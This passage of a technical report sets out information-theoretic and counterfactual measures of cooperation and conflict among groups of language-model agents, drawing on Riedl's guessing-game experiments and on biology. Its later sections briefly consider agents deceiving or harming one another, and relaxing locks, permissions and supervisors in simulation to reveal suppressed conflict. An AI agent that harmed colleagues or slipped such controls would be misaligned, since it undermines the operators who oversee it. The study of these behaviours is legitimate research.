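*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a fast or a slow server. If a second agent always chooses the same server, knowing one choice removes all doubt about the other, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the second agent always chooses the opposite server, the mutual information is also 1 bit, because its choice is just as predictable. If it chooses independently, the mutual information is zero. In symbols,

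$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known.

When two agents both carry information about some target $Y$, *partial information decomposition* divides the total into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

Redundancy, $\mathrm{Red}$, is information that either agent provides alone, such as a meeting date that both know. Unique information, $\mathrm{Un}_1$ or $\mathrm{Un}_2$, comes from only one of them. Synergy, $\mathrm{Syn}$, is information available only from the two together, such as the contents of an encrypted file when one agent holds the file and the other holds the key.

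What agents know can be synergistic even if they never help each other. In the evacuation puzzle described earlier, the height of the river and the planned release from the dam rule out the bridge only in combination. The leaders' private facts therefore carry synergy about the right answer even if no one speaks. An investigator has to look for synergy in what the agents do to learn about the group and not just the task.

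### The practical criterion

A full decomposition soon becomes unmanageable. It has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four, as Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) note in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a shortcut that needs no full decomposition, which later papers call the *practical criterion*:

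$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is a signal calculated from the whole group at time $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is what agent $k$ does at that time. The first term measures how well the group signal predicts its own next value. The sum adds up how well each agent alone predicts that value. A positive score means that the group signal holds predictive information that the agents, taken one at a time, do not.

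Two pairs of agents that choose between the servers in every round show how the score behaves. The agents in the first pair are identical copies that always choose the same server and stay with it, though an observer doesn't know in advance which server that is. Let $V$ be their shared choice. Its current value predicts its next value perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. Each agent's current choice also predicts the next value of $V$ perfectly, so the score is $1 - 2 = -1$.

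In the other pair, each agent's choices look like coin tosses, but the *parity* of the two choices, meaning whether they match, stays the same from round to round. This could happen if one agent chooses at random and the other sees that choice before making its own. Let $V$ be the parity. Its current value perfectly predicts its next value, but neither agent's choice alone helps predict it, so the score is $1 - 0 = +1$.

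Perfectly united copies can therefore score below zero, and adding copies lowers the score. With $n$ copies the score is $1-n$, or −9 for ten agents, because the formula subtracts the same bit once for every agent that carries it. For this reason, Rosas and colleagues treat a negative score as inconclusive. They treat a positive score as sufficient evidence of *causal emergence*, their term for a group feature that predicts the future in a way no single part can.

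Their simulation of ten flocking birds has the same difficulty. Each bird flies towards the centre of the flock, aligns with its neighbours and avoids the nearest one, and $V$ is the flock's centre. The score was positive only when avoidance was moderate. Under strong avoidance the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. The flock was most cohesive with no avoidance, when the birds circled together. Its centre was then very predictable, but the information from the individual birds added up to even more, so the score was not positive.

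Text can show a similar pattern. Goodall and colleagues calculated a related score for student essays, using the premises of an argument as sources and its claim as the target. The average score was −0.34 for claims with two premises, −0.87 with three and −1.41 with four. Scores for groups of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct the score by adding back the information that it subtracts too often. The first step of their correction is

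$$\Psi' = \Psi + (n-1)\,I_\cap$$

where $I_\cap$ is the information about the next value of $V$ that every agent provides alone. Further steps do the same for information that smaller subsets share. For the two copies, $I_\cap$ is 1 bit and the score rises from −1 to 0. The parity pair has no shared information and stays at +1. The correction removes the penalty for unity but does not reward it, since the copies now score the same as two agents that behave at random.

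The score can also be positive when agents don't interact. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each stays with its previous server 90% of the time. Their parity then persists in 82% of rounds ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so it carries about 0.32 bits of information about its next value. Neither agent's choice alone predicts the parity, because a match depends just as much on the other agent. The score is therefore +0.32.

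Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn about results of this form. They write that when the subtracted terms are all close to zero, a positive score reflects the group signal and not synergy. But the subtracted terms are also zero for the parity pair, in which one agent does respond to the other. An investigator can separate the two cases by testing whether each agent's own past predicts its next choice, which it does for the agents with habits but not for the parity pair.

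### A guessing game without communication

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used these ideas to test whether groups of agents are more than a collection of individuals. In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 (since superseded) each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or learn the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

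Agents do worse in this game when they are alike. If the target is 217 and all ten agents repeatedly guess the midpoint of the remaining range, they soon reach 21, which gives a total of 210, and 22, which gives 220. They can never reach 217, because ten identical guesses add up to a multiple of ten. To reach it, they have to guess differently, for example with three agents guessing 21 and seven guessing 22.

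Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** each agent also received a character with a name, an occupation and a personality.
- **Persona and others:** the agents received characters and an instruction to think about what others might guess, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

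For each round, Riedl recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target. The group signal $V$ was the error in the total. Riedl reduced both measures to two categories, roughly high and low, and then applied three tests. The first was the practical criterion. The second measured the synergistic information that two agents' current guesses carry about their joint next guesses, and took the median over all pairs. The third measured how well three agents jointly predict the next group error, and how much this improves on the best prediction from any two of them.

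Small samples tend to inflate such measures, so Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled records. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which broke the link between an agent and its role. The other rearranged the rounds. Subtracting the median shuffled score from the observed score gives a corrected value.

The paper describes the shuffling of rounds in two different ways. In the main text, the shuffle keeps each agent's own history but breaks the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps the agents aligned but breaks the order of events. A score higher than the one from the second shuffle might only mean that one round helps predict the next, which would also be true if each agent followed the feedback on its own.

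The results differed between conditions:

| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected practical criterion above zero | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the group error | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Three agents add to the best pair | Slightly (p = 0.03) | No | No |

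Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a mere aggregate of agents into an integrated collective. The last two rows are the best evidence for a change. Agents' behavior helped predict the group's error only when they were instructed to think about others, and pairs of agents predicted it about as well as triplets did. Riedl interprets this as agents converging on a shared approach, which makes the group stable but its information redundant. In a separate statistical model, agents differed from one another more consistently in the persona condition than in the plain one, and more consistently still with the added instruction.

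The added instruction changed how the agents coordinated, but the groups' success rates in the game did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

### Synergy, redundancy and success

In Riedl's games, a group stops when it succeeds, so failing groups play longer and have more time to develop complex patterns. A simple comparison of synergy with performance could therefore make synergy look like a cause of failure. To avoid this, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23% of the groups had already finished by then, so Riedl weighted the remaining groups to compensate.

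The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither did so alone. Riedl estimates that each amplifies the benefit of the other by 27%. This may be because the agents' guesses must add up to 217, which requires nearly all of them to guess 21 or 22 but not all to guess the same number. If their guesses differ without this rough agreement, the total could be anywhere.

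This is an association, and the evidence that the instruction improved success by increasing synergy is weaker. The estimated indirect effect was 0.034, with an interval that reaches zero (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and condition. The table shows success rates, followed in brackets by the share of groups whose agents differed consistently from one another.

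| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% (86%) | 14% (92%) | 5.5% (80%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% (68%) | 59% (77%) | 61% (86%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% (64%) | 75% (77%) | 71% (86%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% (89%) | 71% (94%) | 58% (97%) |

Giving agents characters raised the success rate for every model, but adding the instruction to think about others lowered it for three of the four. Agents of the smallest model differed from one another in most groups but still usually failed, so consistent differences alone do not indicate useful roles.

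Qwen3's difficulties show how hard it can be to reason about unseen partners. After hearing that 8 was too low and 9 too high, some agents looked for a whole number between them, without considering that the others' guesses had changed. Others tried to model their partners and could not stop reasoning. Riedl had to tell Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once.

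### How far to trust the estimates

Only about 3.5% of the individual GPT-4.1 groups passed the practical criterion at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. But a test that combined all the groups was highly significant, and the corrected scores were above zero on average. The effect can therefore be detected across hundreds of groups but not reliably in a single group, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to assess just one.

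The choice of baseline can also reverse a result. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed a linear trend over time, pair synergy was clearly present in the plain and persona conditions (p < 0.001) but absent with the added instruction (p = 0.99). When the baseline was a simulated agent that mechanically guessed midpoints, only the condition with the added instruction showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the simulated agent the stricter baseline because it removes patterns that agents would produce without coordinating. That seems right for this game, but few ordinary tasks have such an obvious model of an agent working alone.

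The result also depends on $V$. For the parity pair, the score is +1 if $V$ is whether the choices match, about 0.07 if $V$ is whether both agents chose the fast server, and zero if $V$ is one agent's own choice. In the guessing game, the error in the total is a natural choice for $V$ because the agents are trying to reduce it. Riedl also tried a statistical summary of all the guesses as an alternative, a check that other studies could copy. For a team that writes a report, $V$ might be the length of the draft, the number of open questions or a reader's rating, and each could give a different result.

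### Claims of emergence and competing definitions

Researchers often call a group synergistic when it outperforms its members, as Fan and colleagues do when the collaboration gain is above 1. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims are too informal to compare or even dispute, because "synergy" can mean a performance gain, an interaction between parts of a neural network, or the benefit of working with a person. They propose a single criterion, that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

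Riedl and Rosas apply the idea to parts of a language model, to Riedl's guessing groups and to people working with AI. In the last case, they argue for synergy by elimination, without calculating every part. On questions that the AI could not answer alone, its unique contribution had to be near zero, and on questions that people found hard, the redundant part had to be small. People with access to the AI still improved on questions it could not solve. Riedl and Rosas attribute the remaining improvement to synergy, including cases in which the AI prompted someone to recall something they already knew.

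The criterion would make claims easier to test. It would also prevent the common error of inferring interaction from better performance, since several agents searching in parallel can outperform one agent without interacting. But Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the decomposition does not specify how to calculate its parts. For two sources there are three equations and four unknowns, so researchers must first choose a definition of redundancy. Many definitions exist, some rest on requirements that contradict one another, and none is best for every purpose.

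The choice of definition changes the result even in a simple case. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two agents both report a fault, and each reports a fault half of the time, independently of the other. Together, their reports provide 0.81 bits of information about the alarm, and each alone provides 0.31 bits. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which gives a redundancy of 0.31 bits and a synergy of 0.50 bits. Riedl and Rosas use a definition based on what someone could disclose without revealing either report, and obtain a synergy of 0.31 bits for the same case.

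A more troubling case is a pair of agents that ignore each other and never switch servers. Suppose the target is both agents' next choices. The agents jointly provide 2 bits, and each provides 1 bit about its own choice, so intuitively all of the information is unique. The common definition instead gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. The definition in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result, and the test of pair synergy uses this kind of target. Agents that merely have stable habits could therefore appear synergistic, which makes the baselines in that experiment especially important.

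Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting a second definition that could disagree with the first, and testing the whole calculation on small cases with known answers. They also separate synergy in behaviour from synergy in the mechanism that produces it. Finding the mechanism requires an intervention, such as removing an agent or changing a prompt at random.

### Integrated information

*Integrated information* (Φ) measures how much a system's parts depend on one another as a whole. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues proposed it as a measure of consciousness in brains. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2017) applied it to groups of people and computers, and treated whether a group can be conscious as a mainly philosophical question. This report likewise treats a high value as a sign of integration, not of consciousness.

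A digital camera with a million light sensors can record an enormous number of different images, but each sensor responds only to its own patch of light. Splitting the camera into two halves would lose nothing, so its Φ is zero. To calculate Φ for a group, an investigator divides the members into parts and compares how well the parts explain their own histories separately with how well the whole group does:

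$$\Phi = \sum_{k} H(M^k_0 \mid M^k_1) - H(X_0 \mid X_1)$$

Here $M^k_0$ and $M^k_1$ are the states of part $k$ at an earlier and a later time, and $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the states of the whole group. The sum is the uncertainty that remains when each part is considered alone, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains for the whole group.

The definition uses the division of the group into the two parts that are most independent of each other, because a group is integrated only to the extent that even these parts depend on each other. Finding this division requires testing every way to split the group in two. For $n$ agents there are $2^{n-1}-1$ ways, which is 7 for four agents, 511 for ten and about 537 million for thirty. For larger groups, researchers use shortcuts such as treating every member as a separate part.

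Each pair of server-choosing agents can be divided in only one way, so its Φ is easy to calculate. The table compares this Φ with the practical criterion. In the third row, the agents never change servers.

| Pair of agents | Group signal $V$ | Practical criterion | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies that stay with one server | The shared choice | −1 | 0 |
| Random choices whose parity persists | Whether the choices match | +1 | 1 |
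| Each agent repeats its own choice and ignores the other | Whether the choices match | +1 | 0 |
| Both agents follow the same new coin toss each round | The shared choice | 0 | 1 |

Φ correctly distinguishes the parity pair from the agents that ignore each other, which the practical criterion cannot do. But this version of Φ also gives a full bit to two agents that never interact and only follow the same coin toss. Copies of a model that receive the same news or the same error message could therefore look integrated. Neither measure gives a high score to the copies that stay together on one server.

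Engel and Malone first tested Φ on 68 groups of four people, using only a record of who was communicating at each moment. For groups that met face to face, Φ was highest when the researchers compared moments about two seconds apart, roughly the time it takes someone to hear a remark and respond. Φ had a correlation of 0.40 with the collective-intelligence factor in these groups and 0.35 in groups that used text chat. Among groups of Wikipedia editors, its correlations with article quality were only 0.07 to 0.13.

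The result for small groups is promising because calculating Φ didn't require reading the messages or setting a special test. But Φ may partly be measuring something simpler, how equally members take turns. Φ here depends on who spoke when, and earlier research found that groups do better when turns are more equal. Engel and Malone list equal participation among the measures that future studies should compare with Φ.

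### The parasite objection

All of these measures depend on joint statistics, meaning how often the agents' actions occur together and in what order. They don't depend on what the agents gain, which is a decisive objection to using them as measures of cooperation.

If both agents in the parity pair gain when they choose different servers, because neither then slows the other down, their payoffs have a correlation of 1. If one agent's task is instead to obstruct the other, it gains when they share a server and the other gains when they don't, so the correlation is −1. For the same record of choices, the practical criterion is +1 and Φ is 1 in both cases. Changing the payoffs would usually change what the agents do, which might change the scores, but the scores would not necessarily fall when the agents became rivals. For example, a pursuer that closely tracks its target may be more tightly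 coupled to it than two teammates are to each other.

The same problem arises with the malaria parasite, which Queller and Strassmann do not count as part of its host. A biologist who measured only how well the parasite's state predicts the host's, or the reverse, could find a lot of integration.

Using a payoff as the group signal does not solve the problem, because mutual information has no sign. If one agent's choice completely determines whether another succeeds, the choice provides the same amount of information whether it always helps or always harms. The correlations used to measure goal agreement do have a sign, so they can supply the missing distinction between help and harm.

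Conversations between people offer some evidence that stronger influence is not always better. Goodall and colleagues measured how much one speaker's words help a language model predict what the other says next. In 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a therapy meant to draw out the client's own reasons to change, the therapist's influence on the client averaged 0.76 in high-quality sessions and 1.62 in low-quality ones. Goodall and colleagues suggest that the weaker therapists directed the conversation while the better ones followed the client's lead. Only 23 of the sessions were low-quality, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The same method could measure influence between agents that exchange text, but a high value could come from useful advice, pressure or deception.

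The measures can also miss cooperation. Two agents might divide a job at the start and then work separately until they combine the results. Their actions in between would show little integration, even though dividing the job helped them both. Copies that succeed by all keeping to one fixed choice would score no higher than zero on either measure.

In Riedl's experiment, the agents in all three conditions wanted the same total, so their goals agreed perfectly, but their patterns of coordination differed between conditions. Because goals and joint statistics can each change while the other stays the same, an investigator has to measure both.

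These measures may be most useful for deciding which agents belong to a collective. If ten agents can be divided into two sets of five with almost no loss of predictive information, they may be two collectives running on the same system. Before concluding that the agents affect one another, the investigator should rule out a shared cue, for example by giving the two sets different inputs or delaying the messages between them.

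## Placing one system on both axes

Placing a system on Queller and Strassmann's plane requires two totals, one for cooperation and one for conflict. An investigator could get both by estimating how each agent affects every other agent, then adding up the gains and the losses separately. This procedure illustrates how the measures could fit together, but it is not an established test.

### Choices to make first

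The investigator has to decide which agents are parts of the collective. A supervisor that reviews every agent's work could be a member or a control the operator placed around the group. If it is a member, its rejections count as effects of one part on another.

The investigator also needs a standard for what counts as a benefit. The example below uses the goals in the prompts, and a second table can use the collective's task.

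The time window matters because an act can do harm at first and good later. When a checker rejects a draft, the drafter may lose ten minutes that afternoon but avoid an hour of corrections the next day.

The baseline is what an agent would have had without the other's influence, and changing the baseline can reverse the result. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, studied a team of AI agents that answers medical questions. When they gave three of the agents a different underlying model, the team's score on a test of medical ethics rose by 4 percentage points. When they removed three agents, it fell by 4.6 points. An agent can therefore be harmful compared with a better agent in the same role and still be helpful compared with no agent.

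### A table of effects

For each ordered pair of agents, the investigator runs the collective as usual, then runs it again with the influence of agent $i$ on agent $j$ blocked. The effect of $i$ on $j$ is

$$e_{ij} = u_j(\text{usual run}) - u_j(\text{run without } i\text{'s influence on } j)$$

where $u_j$ is agent $j$'s average score. The pairs are ordered because help need not be mutual. The two totals are

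$$\text{cooperation} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(e_{ij}, 0), \qquad \text{conflict} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(-e_{ij}, 0)$$

Some effects don't belong in these totals. If one agent tricked another into helping it, the gain fails the purpose condition. A loss counts as conflict only if rerunning the system with identical goals for all agents shows that a difference in goals caused it. Otherwise, it is interference or unclassified harm.

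Suppose a searcher, a drafter and a checker produce a report, and every effect qualifies. The searcher's instructions reward it for covering many topics, the drafter's for finishing quickly, and the checker's for catching errors.

| Agent that acts | Effect on searcher | Effect on drafter | Effect on checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | – | +4 | +2 |
| Drafter | 0 | – | +3 |
| Checker | −1 | −2 | – |

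The searcher's material helps both the drafter and the checker, and the drafter helps the checker by marking the claims it is unsure about. The checker slows the drafter down by rejecting drafts and takes some of the searcher's time by asking for better sources. The gains add up to 9 and the losses to 3.

In another team of three, each agent helps each of the others by 1 point. There are six ordered pairs, so cooperation is 6 and conflict is 0. Both teams have a net gain of 6, so a measure of overall performance would not distinguish them. But the first team might do better if its members had less reason to clash, while the second can improve only if its members help one another more.

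Scoring pairs has some precedent. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) describes a tool for explaining the behaviour of trained agents that reports pairwise synergies as well as each agent's own contribution.

### How to remove an influence

If the investigator deletes the searcher, the drafter's score may collapse simply because nobody does the searcher's job. If the investigator instead blocks only the messages and files that the searcher sends to the drafter, the searcher can still help the checker. Some of its influence may still reach the drafter through the checker, so the investigator should state whether the table covers only direct effects.

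*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) describes an alternative to removing an agent, which is to average over the outputs it might have produced. This works even in systems that stop when one agent is missing. But it compares the agent with its own usual behaviour, so the effects average to zero over many runs, however helpful the agent is. Removal therefore suits the table better.

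Asking a language model to predict the effect of the removal takes less work but is unreliable. Lu and colleagues tried this with crafting tasks in Minecraft, and the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases. Most of the errors were predictions that a reduced team would succeed when it failed.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that real reruns require many model calls, and that one change can alter everything the agents write afterwards. Their method instead uses a single run and traces the content of the final answer back to the agents that introduced or transformed it. For a team of three agents that answered medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every combination of agents, and it ranked the agents similarly (a Kendall correlation of 0.81).

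This method measures gains better than losses. If every item in the scoring scheme has a positive weight, adding an agent can never lower the calculated value, so an agent that deleted a colleague's work would not get a negative score.

### Effects that need three agents

An agent's effect can depend on who else is present. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, a program chooses between two agents' answers and picks the first agent's 80% of the time. If only the first agent is right, removing it lowers the expected score by 0.8. If both are right, removing it doesn't change the expected score, even though its answer is still right. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that one number per agent can account for the value of every possible group only if the agents never interact.

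A table of pairs has a similar limitation, because two agents can affect a third jointly. Suppose a drafter gains 6 points from reading an encrypted file, and one agent has the file while another has the key. In a second case, two agents each have the same unencrypted file.

| Agents that can reach the drafter | File and key | Two copies of one file |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 6 |
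| Second only | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of effects, blocking one agent at a time | 12 | 0 |

The drafter gains 6 points in both cases, but the table of effects would record 12 in one and 0 in the other. Harm can be miscounted in the same way. If a third agent's requests fail only when two others are using a server at once, blocking either of those two prevents the failures, so the table counts the loss twice, once for each agent.

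The *Shapley value* avoids this error. It is an agent's average effect over all the orders in which the agents could join. Each helper gets 3 points in both cases, and the total is the correct 6. A separate term shows how the two helpers interact:

$$c_{12} = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the drafter's gain. This term is +6 for the file and key and −6 for the two copies. Jiang and colleagues use terms of this kind for content that several agents support jointly. A negative value here indicates overlap between two kinds of help, not conflict.

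Shapley values require many more tests in larger groups. With ten agents, each recipient has nine possible helpers, which makes 512 combinations to test. When Lu and colleagues ranked agents by their effect on a whole team, computing Shapley values used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as blocking one agent at a time. The two methods' rankings agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82. But on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role, the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50. A reasonable compromise would be to block agents one at a time, then test combinations of agents that have similar roles or hold related information.

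### Group size and random error

The totals usually grow with the number of agents, so dividing them by that number makes groups of different sizes easier to compare. Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, which is $n(n-1)$ for $n$ agents, can make large groups look uncooperative. If each agent gets 5 points of help from one partner and nothing from anyone else, the average per pair is 2.5 in a group of three, which has 6 pairs, and about 0.56 in a group of ten, which has 90. The average per agent is 5 in both groups. Per agent, the report team scores 3 for cooperation and 1 for conflict.

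Adding up the effects also requires a common scale. Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues note that biologists have the same difficulty comparing very different organisms, and that fitness is the only measure all organisms share. If the agents' scores have no common unit, the investigator can instead count how many effects are positive, negative or zero. The report team has three positive effects, two negative ones and one zero.

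A less obvious problem is that random error tends to inflate both totals. Suppose six effects are all truly zero, but each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. About half of the measurements will be positive and half negative, so the expected totals are 2.4 for cooperation and 2.4 for conflict. The net effect has no such bias, because the errors tend to cancel out. To correct the totals, the investigator can compare two batches of usual runs, in which nothing was blocked, and see how much apparent help and harm arise by chance.

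### What the other measures add

The table of effects shows who gains and who loses, but not why. Other measures can help to explain its entries or check them.

| Measure | What it adds | What it should agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Goal agreement | Potential conflict for each pair | Not necessarily any observed effect |
| Use of private facts | A reason for a gain, or for its absence | Gains from agents that hold those facts |
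| Overwritten files, undone steps, waiting time | A reason for a loss | The size of the losses |
| Collaboration gain | A check on the total | Gains minus losses and coordination costs, on the same score |
| Information integration | Which agents influence one another | The size of the effects, whatever their sign |

Given the parasite objection, a high integration score cannot show whether an effect is help or harm, but it can still reveal an error in the table. If two agents' actions depend strongly on each other but the table lists both effects as zero, the agents may be reacting to a shared cue, or help and harm may cancel out within the pair.

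If two measures track the same thing, they should rise and fall together across many groups. For example, groups that use more of their private facts should show larger gains. Measures of help should also agree more closely with one another than with measures of harm. If they don't, all the measures may reflect something else, such as the ability of the underlying model. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of convergent evidence because scientists still understand little about how language models behave.

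Some disagreement between measures is informative. If two agents have opposed goals but no observed losses, they may be under control, may not have noticed that their goals conflict, or may have found a good compromise.

In the medical team, the agents' ranking by contribution to diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking on ethics. Giving the specialist a different model slightly lowered the team's accuracy but raised its ethics score by 0.06. Changing the safety reviewer's model lowered both. Both rankings are valid, but averaging them would hide the opposite effects that the specialist's model has on accuracy and ethics.

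A single score for organismality would have a similar weakness. If a point of conflict cancels a point of cooperation, the report team (9 for cooperation, 3 for conflict) and the evenly helpful team (6 and 0) tie at 6. The evenly helpful team scores higher, 6 to 3, if conflict counts double, and the report team scores higher, 15 to 12, if cooperation counts double. The definition of an organism gives no reason to prefer any of these weights.

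A profile is safer than a single combined score because it lets readers choose their own weights. It would list cooperation, conflict, interference and potential conflict, along with the test's standard, baseline and range of conditions. The disadvantage is that two profiles may have no clear ranking, but that may be the correct result for groups that differ in kind.

### Absent and controlled conflict

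A collective can have little conflict because its members have nothing to gain from harming one another, or because something stops them. Queller and Strassmann accept both kinds of group as organisms. In *The social organism*, they require "strong control of intraorganism conflicts" but allow some conflict to remain.

Social insects show how much conflict such control can hide. In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers have functional ovaries and can lay eggs that become males. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* explains that a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so she should prefer to rear her own. Yet workers often produce few or no males while a queen is present. Other workers may police them by removing their eggs or attacking those whose ovaries are active. The number of workers' sons could be zero both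 in a colony with policing and in one where workers are sterile, but if the policing stopped, the number would rise in the first colony.

Bourke describes a hypothesis that control and colony size reinforce each other. Control reduces the harm from conflict, which lets colonies grow. In a large colony, any one worker has less chance of replacing the queen or dominating the others, so conflict becomes easier to control. This may not carry over to AI agents, because an agent with permission to delete shared files can do so as easily in a team of a thousand as in a team of three.

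Agents have their own forms of policing, and an investigator can relax each of them in a simulation:

| Control | Harm it prevents | How to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Two agents change one file at the same time | Let both edit it, and keep every version |
| Permission | An agent changes another's files or spends its budget | Grant access to simulated files and budgets |
| Supervisor | A harmful action reaches the other agents | Let the supervisor record objections without blocking anything |

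If losses total 1 point with a permission system and 10 points without it, the system was preventing 9 points of harm. If losses stay at 1 without it, either the agents were not inclined to harm one another in that way or another control was still stopping them. Some controls, especially locks, may mostly prevent accidents, so the investigator should repeat the test without the control and give the agents identical goals.

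The simulation should be a closed copy of the agents' workplace, so that any harm stays inside it. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, which here could mean relaxing one control at a time. But two controls may prevent the same harm, and relaxing only one would then change nothing, so the investigator should also relax controls together.

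Agents may also keep out of a forbidden folder because they expect a refusal, and so never discover that the rule is gone. To rule this out, the investigator can run one version in which the prompt states the new permissions. Logs from ordinary work are easier to collect. If they show that the system refused an agent's attempt to change a colleague's file, the attempt resembles a worker insect's egg that other workers removed. An absence of refusals is weaker evidence, because the agents may know the rules.

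The plane records actual conflict, so a group whose conflict is controlled has the same position as a group with none. The profile should still distinguish them, because a group that depends on a control could move far to the right if the control failed. The choice of parts also determines whether the group controls its own conflict. Honeybee workers that police one another are members of the colony, so the colony controls its own conflict. If an operator's permission system keeps conflict among agents low, the low conflict is a property of the agents and the permission system together.

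### A region instead of a point

Even with the same controls, a group may behave differently under different conditions. Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues call their approach *contextual organismality*, and suggest four questions for studying it:

1. Does the group's level of cooperation and conflict change?
2. When does it change, and under what conditions?
3. Which traits make the change possible?
4. Do different groups change under similar conditions or through similar traits?

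When a honeybee colony reproduces, the potential new queens fight to the death and do not cooperate at all. Once only one queen remains, the colony becomes highly cooperative, with little conflict. This change depends on the stage of the colony's life, and the relevant traits include the queens' fighting ability.

Well-fed cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium* hunt bacteria separately and compete. When they starve, they gather into a slug, and some of the cells die to form a stalk that helps the others disperse. A biologist who watched only one stage would place the cells among the competitors if they were well fed, or near the organisms if they had formed a slug.

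Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues therefore draw these groups as clouds on the plane. They also suggest that consistency across contexts can help identify an organism, provided that cooperation stays high and conflict low. For example, pregnancy and autoimmune disease can increase conflict within a human body, but not enough to cast doubt on whether it is an organism.

The conditions to vary for a collective of agents include the budget, the deadline, the number of agents and the type of task. Suppose a coding team scores 8 for cooperation and 1 for conflict with a generous token budget, but 3 and 6 with a tight one. The averages, 5.5 and 3.5, describe neither situation. Reporting both points and the budget at which the scores start to change would be more useful.

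The direction of such a change is hard to predict. Starvation makes amoebae cooperate, but a shortage of tokens could make agents compete for them. Group size can also have a surprising effect. In the dining philosophers test, Gemini agents deadlocked far less often in groups of ten than in groups of five.

The questions about traits also require experiments. If a team cooperates under a tight budget only when its agents can see one another's spending, that visibility may be the trait that matters. Repeating the experiment with teams that use other models would show whether the effect is general to such groups or specific to one model.

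A description can also apply to a single activity. Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that honeybee foraging has the properties of a superorganism, instead of applying the label to the whole colony. Similarly, a team of agents might be close to an organism when it searches for material but much less so when it divides its budget.

### The three example collectives

The positions of the three collectives introduced at the start are expected rather than measured, and the plane has no numerical boundaries between its regions.

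| Collective | Likely region, judged by the goals in the prompts | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies writing a program | Between simple groups and organisms | More sharing of plans would move it up |
| Mixed team writing a report | Between societies and organisms | A shared goal could move it left |
| Agents bargaining over a machine | Mostly among societies | Failed talks could move it towards the competitors |

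The copies are all working toward the same program, so their conflict should be close to zero. Their cooperation could range from very low, if each works on its own part without communicating, to high, if they explain their plans and keep to them. Even near the top left, the copies might not be highly organismal, because they could interfere with each other in the way experiments with pairs of coding agents suggest.

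Like the searcher, drafter and checker, the mixed team would cooperate a good deal and have some conflict over speed. If the agents were judged by the quality of the report, most of that conflict would probably disappear. Both results would be correct if the agents kept their separate instructions, because they could improve the report while making one another's assignments harder.

The bargaining pair needs more than one baseline. Suppose the agents agree on a price of 70 dollars. With no deal as the baseline, cooperation in the table is 40 (the clients' total gain) and conflict is 0. These values leave out the struggle over the price, which appears when the baseline is a deal at the midpoint of 80 dollars. Compared with that deal, the seller's client loses 10 dollars and the buyer's client gains 10.

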